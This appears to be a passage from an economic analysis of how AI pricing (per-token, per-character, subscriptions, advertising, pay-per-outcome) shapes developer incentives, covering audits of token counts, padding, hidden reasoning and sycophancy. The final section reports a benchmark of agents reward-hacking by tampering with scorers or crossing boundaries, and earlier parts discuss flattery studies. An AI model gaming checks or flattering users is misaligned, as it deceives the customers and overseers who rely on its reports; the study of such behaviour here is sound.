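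Velasco and colleagues proved that under this kind of disclosure, finding the longest split that would still look plausible is NP-hard. They showed that a fast method for finding it would also solve the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to determine whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

But a dishonest seller can profit from any plausible split that is longer than the true one, not just the longest, and splits close to the true one often look plausible. As a proof of concept, the researchers wrote a program that splits some tokens further, runs the model once to check whether the result is plausible, and reports the true split if it isn't. They tried it on 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the program overcharged by up to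 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. On a correct bill of $10,000, that would be up to $1,120, $180 or $28 extra. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the check.

These figures come from a setting that makes the model's word choices unusually varied, as a customer might want for creative writing. A seller probably has less room to cheat on more predictable work. But a seller that discloses no probabilities doesn't have to make its splits plausible, and could report every character as a separate token.

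### Charging by the character

Per-character pricing removes the seller's gain from misreporting how a text was split into tokens. Velasco and colleagues proved that no other pricing does this if the price is a sum over tokens and every character costs the same. The seller gains nothing by changing the split only if every split of a text costs the same. One possible split is into single characters, so a token must cost exactly as much as its characters would separately.

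A seller can convert its per-token price to a per-character price by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. At about four characters per token, Claude Opus 5.5's $20 per million output tokens becomes $5 per million characters. "Damascus" would then cost 0.004 cents however the seller split it into tokens, and the customer could check the bill by counting characters.

The seller's costs would still depend on tokens, so some answers would be less profitable than others. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a seller that had earned a 20% margin on tokens still made money on 92.4% of answers. It lost money on text with few characters per token, which includes many answers in languages other than English. The conference summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* presents this as a benefit for speakers of those languages, who currently pay more because their text uses more tokens.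 It could also give sellers a reason to neglect those speakers.

Per-character pricing does not discourage padding, because padding adds characters as well as tokens. It also doesn't let customers check the charge for reasoning they can't see.

### Auditing the count

Another option is to keep token prices and have an independent auditor check the counts. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Rodriguez (2026), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this. The auditor sends the seller a series of prompts. For each answer, it uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. It then subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get the excess, E, and updates a running score that starts at 1:

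new score = old score × (1 + λE)

The number λ controls how strongly the score reacts. If the seller is honest, E averages zero, so the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor flags the seller when the score passes 20. An honest seller has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever being flagged.

In the test on Llama-3.2-1B, λ was 0.07. If a seller's excess were two tokens on every answer, the score would rise by 14% each time and pass 20 on the 23rd answer. Real answers vary more. In the experiments, the audit caught simulated dishonest sellers within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each of three models.

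The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but the developer of a closed model would have to grant access. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act can already require access to the source code of high-risk systems. But the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, so it may not help with a billing dispute. The auditor can also use old bills, so a seller can't escape detection by becoming honest when the audit starts.

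The method also has a proof that it will eventually catch a dishonest seller, but the proof assumes that the seller keeps misreporting in the same way. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest seller could evade this method and two other audits, because all three rely on evidence that the seller controls. They conclude that reliable billing needs independent evidence of the computation, for example from secure hardware or a third party that reruns the request.

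### How much agents' token use varies

Even when a provider bills honestly, the cost of using an agent is hard to predict. In April 2026, Bai, Huang and colleagues reported in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* how many tokens eight models used on 500 real software problems. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model tried each problem four times.

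In the most extreme case, two runs by the same agent on the same problem differed in cost by a factor of 30. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose modestly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off.

Agents also used many tokens on tasks they failed. All eight models failed 100 of the problems, and all eight solved another 230. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per problem on the first group than on the second, whereas Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. A per-token seller that fixed this would lose revenue on every such task, although it might win customers who were tired of paying for failures.

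The researchers also asked each model to inspect the code and predict how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match, and every model tended to underestimate. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task, so a rough warning before an expensive job may be affordable. Human experts' time estimates were also a poor guide to token use. Of the problems they expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

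This variation makes overcharging hard to notice. If the most expensive of four runs typically costs twice as much as the cheapest, a customer who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 10% overcharge would have to run the same task about 200 times before it began and 200 times after, which most customers never do.

### Whether anyone has overcharged

The studies of misreporting show that overcharging could be profitable, but they used simulated sellers. The best evidence about real bills concerns third-party gateways, which resell access to several developers' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues sent the same questions to ten gateways and to the developers' own services. For GPT-4o, they compared each bill with the published price and the reported token use. The bills from OpenAI and eight of the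 gateways matched exactly. The other two gateways overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

A matching bill doesn't rule out inflated output. One of the eight gateways charged for about 365,000 output tokens, compared with 201,000 from OpenAI for almost the same amount of input. The gateway may have used a different model or added instructions that lengthened its answers, so this doesn't prove dishonesty.

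Chen and colleagues looked for deliberately lengthened answers at 15 third-party services. They sent each of 20 questions twice, once with an added request for more detail. If a service has already made the model wordy, the request should add little. This was the case at seven of the 15 services. The researchers say this does not establish intent, and they count any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them.

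The results may also partly reflect differences between models. The test flagged none of the four services offering GPT-4o mini, but six of the eight offering GPT-5.4 or its mini version. The researchers had calibrated the test on open models, and the newer GPT models may respond less to a request for detail. That can't easily explain why services offering the same model got different results, though with only 20 questions each, some of the difference could be chance.

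None of these studies found a developer misreporting its own token counts. Velasco and colleagues argue that reputation is not enough protection, since carmakers with well-known brands falsified emissions data, but they worry more about the many small sellers, which have less reputation to lose. Their greater worry about small sellers seems right, because a large developer would be risking a much bigger business and more employees would have to keep the secret.

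### Checking, padding and hidden reasoning

Extra tokens can make an agent's work safer. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's work into phases and found that 16.6% of its steps went to testing and verification. Under per-token pricing the customer pays for those tests, so the developer has no direct financial reason to remove them, whereas under a flat fee the developer would save money by removing them.

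But a long run is not necessarily a careful one. In the study's more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often. Some of that may have been useful double-checking, but much of it looked like repeating work without making progress.

The pressures that restrain padding can also reduce checking. A customer who compares agents by cost per completed task may prefer one that skips its tests, unless the customer also records the bugs that appear later. Spending limits can have a similar effect because testing tends to come near the end of a job, so an agent that reaches its limit is likely to have changed the code without testing it.

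Hidden reasoning makes it harder for customers to tell checking from padding. OpenAI's API doesn't show reasoning tokens but bills them as output tokens, according to company documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). One request shown in that paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would cost 13 cents at GPT-6 Astra's current price. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) connects token billing to the economics of credence goods, which are services that buyers can't easily evaluate. Car repair is one example, since a driver may never learn whether the old part needed replacing.

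*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate the charge for hidden reasoning. The seller can report tokens that the model never wrote, or it can instruct the model to reason for longer than the question needs. An accurate token count would not reveal the second, because the model did write those tokens. An auditor would have to judge whether the extra tokens improved the answer.

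Developers also have reasons unrelated to billing for hiding a model's reasoning. Hoque and colleagues explain that publishing it could help competitors copy the model, expose private information and make the model's safety measures easier to attack. But hiding it also limits outside oversight. A customer who receives only a short summary can't tell whether the model spent 2,624 tokens testing its answer or repeating itself, or whether it considered doing something the customer had forbidden. The developer can read the full reasoning, so the customer has to trust the developer about both the bill and the model's behaviour.

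## Subscriptions and advertising: fixed fees, usage limits and time spent

A fixed fee removes a developer's reason to pad answers, and in one economic model it also makes the developer invest more in safety. But a flat monthly fee gives the developer a reason to spend less on each answer and to keep subscribers. Advertising can give it a reason to get people to use the product more. There is little evidence that these incentives have changed how AI models behave.

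### Fixed fees for customer firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model lowers each agency's costs but sometimes makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that leaves the agency with fines or a damaged reputation. The developer and the agencies can both make these mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The developer's data helps every agency, but each example from an agency's own records helps that agency more because it fits its work better.

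The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee, decides how much safety training to add, and then decides how much to sell. A safer model is worth more to an agency, so the developer can charge more for it. This is the developer's only reason to invest in safety, because Tsoy assumes that the developer pays nothing when a mistake happens.

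The agencies pay either a fee per token or what Tsoy calls a subscription, which is a fixed sum plus tokens at cost. Consumer subscriptions instead charge a flat fee that covers all tokens up to a quota. Claude's Enterprise plan is closer to Tsoy's subscription because it combines a seat fee with token charges, but it bills tokens at the ordinary rates, which presumably include a profit.

The developer invests more under the fixed sum because it can collect more of the value it creates. A token fee raises the cost of every sale an agency makes, which weakens the agency against its rivals. Each dollar the developer collects this way therefore costs the agency more than a dollar. The exact cost is

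A/(Mq*) = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

Here A is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by a dollar. Mq* is the agency's number of sales, and therefore also the number of dollars the developer would collect from a fee of one dollar per sale. There are m agencies, and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If γ is 0, the ratio is 1 and the form of the fee makes no difference. With ten agencies and γ at 0.9, the ratio is 18.4/11.11, or about 1.66. A fixed sum always costs the agency one dollar for each dollar the developer receives.

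The effect on investment also depends on ρ, which describes how well the developer's data transfers to the agencies' work. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the developer's examples help an agency as much as 10 of the agency's own. When the agencies also do some safety training, the developer's investment under token fees equals its investment under fixed fees divided by the ratio above raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), which is the ratio squared when ρ is 0.5.

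| Competing firms (m) | Similarity of their services (γ) | Cost to a firm of each $1 in token fees | Developer's safety investment under token fees, as a share of that under fixed fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $1.07 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.5 | $1.23 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.9 | $1.25 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.9 | $1.66 | 36% |

Total safety is the same under both fees in all four cases because the agencies make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. Suppose the ten agencies in the last row have as much bargaining power as the developer, and each wants safety training worth 40 of its own examples. An example costs the developer $1 and an agency $10. Under a fixed fee, the developer collects 625 examples, which are worth 25 of each agency's own, and each agency adds 15. Under token fees, the developer collects only 228, worth about 15, and each agency adds about 25. The agencies' customers are equally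 safe, but the total cost rises from about $2,100 to $2,700 because each agency pays separately for work the developer could have done once.

The developer invests too little under either fee. In this example, it stops spending under the fixed fee when another dollar would save the agencies a total of $2, because it would receive only half of that. Under token fees, it stops even earlier, when another dollar would save them $3.31.

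Token fees reduce total safety if the customer firms do no safety training, which is probably usual for small firms. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with ten firms, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, mistakes would cost each firm about 18% more under token fees. This assumes that doubling the effective amount of safety data halves the cost of mistakes.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophic harm and outcome-based fees. The main version has no rival developers, but Tsoy argues in an appendix that rivals would lower fees without changing safety if switching is costly. Another extension makes the developer liable for accidents. In the model, the agencies can see how much the developer has invested before they agree on a fee. If they couldn't, as in the moral hazard problem, the developer would have much less reason to invest, because it could charge the same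 for a less safe AI model.

Fixed fees also earn the developer more in Tsoy's model, which makes Anthropic's 79% share of revenue from metered use puzzling. This may be because a developer with many thousands of customers can't negotiate a separate fee with each, and a single fixed fee would be too high for small firms and too low for large ones. If so, Tsoy's result applies best to large negotiated contracts.

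### Flat monthly fees and heavy use

With a consumer subscription, the developer earns nothing from extra use within the quota. The one-hour coding session described earlier used 62.5 cents' worth of tokens, so a subscriber paying $20 a month who ran 32 such sessions would use tokens worth $20 at list prices. Serving those tokens costs the developer less than $20, but when its computers are full, it would earn more from any sessions beyond the 32nd by selling the tokens at list prices instead.

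Usage quotas are the simplest protection against this, and most of the AI subscriptions in Gupta's count have one. A lower quota can also substitute for ad revenue. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers free-tier users a version without ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

A quota can make a product safer by limiting how much harm one account can do. A romance scammer who needs three thousand messages might have to open several accounts, which costs money and may attract attention. Within the quota, subscribers can also ask a model to check its own work at no extra charge, while customers on metered pricing pay for the additional tokens. But an agent that reaches its quota may stop before testing its work, just as it might at a spending limit. These effects are inferences from how quotas work, and their size is unknown.

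A developer can also save money by using a cheaper model. GPT-6 Luna's tokens sell for a hundredth of the price of GPT-6 Astra's, so if costs are roughly in proportion to prices, answering a subscriber's question with Luna instead saves nearly all of the cost. Subscribers may not notice the switch if the product chooses the model for them. It could make the product safer or less safe, because a weaker model is less useful to someone planning a cyberattack but may be worse at noticing that a medical question describes an emergency.

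Some savings don't affect the answers subscribers get. Friar writes that OpenAI runs high-volume work on lower-cost infrastructure when efficiency matters more than scale. The same model should give the same answers on cheaper machines.

The developer can also keep the same model and give it less time to reason or test. Testing made up about a sixth of the steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding work (see the section on token pricing). If those steps cost as much as the others, an agent that skipped them would save about 10 cents on a 62.5-cent session. Under a flat fee, the developer would keep that saving, while the subscriber would deal with any resulting bugs.

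Less reasoning doesn't seem to worsen every kind of behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked three models for advice at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The share of arguments that favoured the user's existing view changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. This is reassuring about flattery, but it is little evidence about mistakes in code or medicine, where extra reasoning is more likely to help.

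### Keeping subscribers

Subscribers who find the answers worse can cancel, which limits how far a developer can cut costs. For example, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs the developer $8, and 5% of subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months and brings in $240 after costs. If the developer cut its monthly cost to $6 and nobody noticed, it would earn $280 per subscriber. It would still earn more than before unless the share leaving each month rose above about 5.8%.

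Persuading subscribers to stay is worth even more here. Reducing the share who leave from 5% to 4% would raise the value of a subscriber to $300. The developer could do this by making the model more accurate, which helps subscribers, or by making it more flattering or harder to give up, which may not help them. Flattery would also add little to the developer's costs, since an agreeable answer needs no more computing power than a frank one.

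The fee itself doesn't reward time spent. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and hardly uses the product. If both would renew, a developer charging flat fees would prefer a person who gets a good answer in two minutes to one who talks to the model all evening. But people who rarely use a product are probably more likely to cancel it. Friar writes that usage becomes more persistent as AI moves "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability strengthens OpenAI's economics. So a developer may want people to form a habit even if it would prefer each visit to be short.

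### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads. With Go, OpenAI therefore earns both a flat fee and advertising revenue from the same user.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by then ads were available in 89 countries and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

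Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Its annual rate of $1 billion is about 2.5% of the $40 billion rate that Sacra reported for July. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, according to an Advisor Perspectives column (2026). OpenAI's incentive to design ChatGPT around advertising is probably much weaker than Meta's for now, but it will strengthen if ad revenue keeps growing faster than other revenue.

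Advertisers can pay OpenAI for each view of an ad or for each valid click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Payment by view rewards the company for showing more answers with ads next to them, while payment by click rewards it for reaching people who are about to buy something.

More use is profitable only if the ads bring in more than the answers cost, which is harder for a chatbot than for a social network. At list prices, a thousand 300-word answers, each with 1,000 tokens of input, cost about 30 cents with the small model GPT-6 Luna and $30 with the larger GPT-6 Astra. If ads earned $5 per thousand answers, longer conversations would be profitable with Luna but not with Astra. Advertising could therefore encourage a developer to seek more use and to serve it with a cheaper model.

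OpenAI has promised to resist some of these pressures. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence answers, advertisers cannot see conversations, and the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The Advisor Perspectives column calls the promise about time the hardest to keep. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because a change that makes ChatGPT more useful may increase the time people spend with it.

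The promise about answers has some technical support. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a separate system searches for ads that match the conversation, and another language model suggests candidates. This should make it harder for an advertiser to change a particular answer, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from training the main model to keep conversations going, for example by ending each answer with another question.

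OpenAI also limits where ads appear. During the first test, it excluded ads near discussions of health, mental health and politics, and from accounts that it predicted belonged to people under 18. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define personal vulnerability to include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, and in October the company said its placement rules help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. If the rules work, OpenAI earns no ad revenue directly from prolonging a conversation with someone who is grieving. It could still benefit indirectly if that person came to rely on ChatGPT and later saw ads while using it to choose a sofa.

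These exclusions cost the company money, so it has a reason to draw them narrowly. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers won customers through ChatGPT ads at a cost 15.3% below its paid-search benchmark, according to the measurement firm DV Rockerbox. A weight-loss company would probably pay well to appear next to questions about dieting, many of which are also health questions.

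Anthropic, by contrast, says in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain free of ads. In its example, an assistant helping a user who has trouble sleeping would look for the cause, but ads would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would reward a developer for how long and how often people use the product, although the most useful conversation might be a short one.

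Part of that argument also applies to Anthropic's own subscriptions, which earn more if people keep coming back. Its point about conversation length is stronger, because long conversations cost a subscription business money but can earn an advertising business more. Anthropic also says that advertising tends to expand once a company has revenue targets for it. Its own commitment isn't permanent, and it promises only to be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision.

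Google appears to be preparing ads for its Gemini app. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes a job listing for an engineering director at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The job involves using several messages from a conversation to match users with relevant ads. Google has already tested ads in the AI version of its search engine.

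### Lessons from social media moderation

Economists have studied how the choice between advertising and subscriptions affects what social media companies remove. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) built a theoretical model of a platform that moderates its users' posts to maximise profit. In an essay on this work, they explain that a platform funded by ads is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but removes content less aggressively when it does.

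One explanation is that an ad-funded platform needs a large audience. Removing the most offensive posts keeps many people from leaving, but removing milder posts too would start to drive away the people who write and enjoy them. A subscription platform can survive on fewer people who each pay more, so it might serve a group that wants no moderation or one that wants strict moderation.

Liu and colleagues show that a subscription platform always benefits from better moderation technology, while an ad-funded one may not. Suppose a new filter catches the same amount of abuse but deletes fewer harmless jokes by mistake. Subscribers would pay more for a platform that used it. Users of an ad-funded platform pay nothing, so the platform gains only if the filter attracts more people or makes them stay longer. This suggests that subscriptions may give AI developers a stronger reason than ads do to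 invest in filters with fewer false positives.

The comparison has limits. Liu and colleagues prove their results in a theoretical model but do not measure them on real platforms. A chatbot conversation also usually has no audience, so a harmful answer doesn't drive away other users the way an abusive post does.

Advertisers may partly take the audience's place, because they don't want their brands next to harmful content. OpenAI lets qualifying advertisers list phrases to avoid, and it is developing tests of brand suitability with the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS. But OpenAI can satisfy an advertiser by removing the ad from a dangerous conversation without making the conversation safer.

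### Flattery and retention

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them when it shouldn't. Many people suspect that developers make their models sycophantic to keep customers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many ChatGPT users believed the sycophancy was a deliberate business decision. One pointed to an instruction telling an older ChatGPT model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The instruction could well encourage flattery, but it doesn't show why OpenAI wrote it, and users' suspicions aren't evidence of the company's motives.

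Researchers can more easily test whether flattery would help a developer keep its customers. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one, and two of them added an AI that challenged people. People who find talking to others less satisfying may turn to the AI more often, which could help a developer keep them as customers, but this is an inference.

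Conlon and Schwardmann found that people don't want unlimited flattery. They asked 1,500 participants to make decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62% supported what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's.

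Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. In this setting, a developer would have kept more users by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

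People may still like some affirmation and dislike it only when they get more than they are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their results don't show that users would stay with a franker model.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. This is evidence against the fear that competition is making models steadily more flattering. Commercial pressure could still be present, because developers that had already found the level of flattery users like best would have no reason to go further. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results are consistent with this.

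The harm from flattery also depends on how much of it there is. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between participants who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured their existing views. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap, so the extra flattery cancelled most of the benefit of the advice but didn't make decisions more extreme than with no chatbot.

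Sycophancy may be riskier in personal conflicts than in investment decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair a past conflict than people who talked to an AI designed to be the opposite. That comparison doesn't show whether the first group would have been better off without AI.

None of these experiments tracked which paying subscribers cancelled or compared the same product with and without ads. OpenAI could make that second comparison because it has introduced ads country by country, reaching 63 countries in September and 26 more in October, and has kept its more expensive plans ad-free. If conversations on the free tier became longer or more flattering soon after ads arrived in each country, while those on the ad-free plans did not change, advertising would be a likely cause.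 Outside researchers could test for flattery by sending the same questions to both tiers, but only OpenAI has the records to measure time spent and cancellations.

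## Charging only when the AI completes the task

Under outcome-based pricing, the seller pays the computing cost of failed attempts, so it gains by finishing more tasks and wasting fewer tokens. But it also gains when a failed task is counted as complete. How easily that happens depends on how the contract defines success and who checks the results.

### How an outcome contract works

An outcome contract must specify what counts as success, how to measure it, how to decide whether the AI caused it, what triggers a charge and how to resolve disputes. Intercom's Fin, a customer-service agent that costs $0.99 per resolution, is a good example because Intercom publishes detailed rules.

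Suppose the furniture shop uses Fin, and a shopper asks about returning a sofa. Under the definitions on Fin's pricing page, a resolution is confirmed when the shopper indicates that the answer was satisfactory, for example by typing "Ok thanks", and assumed when the shopper "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". A resolution counts as assumed if the shopper stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer.

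A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the shopper gives up. Intercom confirms on the same page that the shop pays $0.99 if a frustrated shopper leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, the shop pays nothing. So Intercom earns more in the short run if Fin is bad at detecting frustration, although the shop can add its own rules for when Fin should hand over.

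The shop may also have to pay when a person helps. If Fin has answered and the shopper hasn't asked for anything more, the shop pays even if one of its staff then joins the conversation. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's fuller guide by Sher, covers shops that have Fin collect information before handing over to a person. If a shopper asks for a person and then stops replying without giving that information, the shop still pays for a resolution. This seems to conflict with the guide's promise that an explicit request for a person is never billable. Under an older copy of Intercom's rules, a conversation also counted as a resolution when a staff member answered the shopper's follow-up question before Fin could. The current rules don't list that case.

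Intercom charges the shop when a conversation reaches a resolved state, and at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. The shop can look up every conversation it was charged for. If the shopper later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. Intercom would probably not cancel the charge if the shopper phoned the shop instead, because Fin would have no record of the call.

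The definition of success can also change while the price stays the same. Fin cost $0.99 per resolution when it launched in March 2023, and shops now pay the same amount when Fin completes a procedure they have set up to end with a handover to staff. This change may make Fin safer, because Intercom no longer loses money by passing the shopper to a person in these cases. Fin's sales prices create a worse incentive. A shop pays $9.99 if Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting the shop's criteria and $0.99 if it doesn't, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when its own product qualifies the buyer. Gupta recommends that every outcome charge come with the version of the definition that applied and evidence the customer can inspect.

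### What other sellers count as success

Zendesk's rule is stricter than Intercom's. In May 2026, Zendesk began charging only for resolutions that a language model confirms within 72 hours of the conversation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Salesforce first charged for each Agentforce conversation and later introduced credits that customers spend on individual actions.

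| Product | What the customer pays for | Price | Can the customer pay when the shopper gives up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom Fin | A confirmed or assumed resolution | $0.99 | Yes, after 24 hours of silence following an answer |
| Zendesk AI agents | A resolution confirmed by a language model | About $1.20 to $1.50 for customers that commit to a volume | Only if the language model confirms it |
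| Salesforce Agentforce, by conversation | A 24-hour session | $2 | Yes |
| Salesforce Agentforce, by credits | Each action, including failed ones | About $0.10 | Yes, for the actions already taken |
| Sierra | An outcome | Not public | Not public |

A language model that reads the whole conversation can detect that a shopper left frustrated, which a timer can't. It may still miss a wrong answer that sounded right, or a refund the agent promised but the shop never sent. Zendesk presumably also chooses the model and its instructions, so it still has some influence over what counts as success.

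PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* reports that some Salesforce customers negotiate contracts that charge according to how much Agentforce raises their revenue or cuts their costs. These results are closer to what customers want, but it is harder to tell whether the AI caused them. Stripe warns in its guidelines that a sale "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality".

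### OpenAI's pay-on-completion contracts

OpenAI trains its own models, so when it charges by outcome, the model's developer bears the risk of failure, rather than a software company between it and the customer.

At the end of August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had in recent months begun letting some major customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support interaction. PYMNTS notes that the report cites one source familiar with the matter, and OpenAI has not announced the change.

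The customers, prices and terms are unknown. The missing terms that matter most for safety are who decides that a task is complete, how long the customer has to object, and whether OpenAI owes anything beyond the fee if the work causes harm. The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from these contracts is also unclear, so the contracts may have little influence on how it trains its models.

OpenAI may also find it hard to charge this way beyond customer service. The Next Web points out that completion is a matter of judgement for the longer jobs OpenAI wants its agents to do. A customer and a developer could easily disagree, for example, about whether an agent has finished a report on a competitor. Amazon's guidance for businesses, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire. Both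 are easy to count, but counting them doesn't show whether the agent unfairly rejected somebody else.

### Paying for failure

Suppose each support conversation costs the seller 5 cents in computing, and the seller charges 99 cents per resolution. If the AI resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations, the seller takes in $594 and spends $50. Resolving another 100 would bring in $99 more, and halving the computing cost would save $25. Per-token pricing doesn't directly reward either change.

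The seller also has a reason to make its agents give up on hopeless tasks, because it pays for the tokens they waste. But it may stop earlier or later than the customer would like. The seller gains from another attempt as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the fee, exceeds the cost of trying. If an attempt at a coding task costs 50 cents and the fee is $2, the seller should stop when the chance falls below 25%. A customer who values the finished work at $20 would want it to continue until the chance fell to 2.5%. In customer service, the seller may instead try for too long. If an attempt costs 5 cents and the fee is 99 cents, the seller gains from another attempt that has more than about a 5% chance of producing a billable resolution, even if the shopper would rather talk to a person.

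When a task fails, the seller also bears only its own losses, not the customer's. If an agent loses some of a company's files while failing to reorganise them, the company owes no fee but has still lost the files.

### Easy cases, early success and late harm

A seller paid by outcome will prefer customers whose problems are easy, much as the American job-training centres had a reason to prefer the most employable trainees. For example, a shop might pay 99 cents each time Intercom's Fin answers a question that the shopper could have answered from the help page. Each shop decides which conversations Fin handles, so Intercom has limited control over how easy the questions are, but any seller can offer better terms to customers with simple questions.

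Mistakes often do the most harm in difficult cases. If a shopper writes that a reclining chair has trapped a child's hand, Fin should quickly pass the conversation to a person. Intercom would normally earn nothing for that handover. The shop can fix this by setting up a procedure for injury reports that ends with a handover, for which Intercom would earn the usual 99 cents.

The definition of a resolution also affects what a vendor earns when its agent admits that it doesn't know. Under Intercom's rules, the shop pays nothing if Fin says it has no answer and a member of staff steps in, or if Fin asks a clarifying question and the shopper never replies. But the shop does pay if Fin guesses and the shopper leaves. Suppose half of the shoppers who get a wrong answer leave without complaining. Wrong guesses would then earn Intercom about 50 cents each on average.

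The rule about clarifying questions makes guessing more profitable for Intercom than asking, though it also sensibly stops shops from paying for conversations in which Fin gave no answer. There is no evidence that Intercom trains Fin to guess, and a shop that finds many wrong answers can stop using it.

Some harm appears only after the charge. For example, Fin might tell the shopper he has 60 days to return the sofa when the limit is 30. He types "Ok thanks", which counts as a confirmed resolution, and brings the sofa back on day 45. If he reopens the conversation to complain, Intercom loses 99 cents, while he or the shop loses the price of a sofa. A harmed third party can't reopen the conversation because they were never in it.

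### When the agent cheats

Agents can also produce false successes themselves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company that tests models, measures how often this happens. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

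| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
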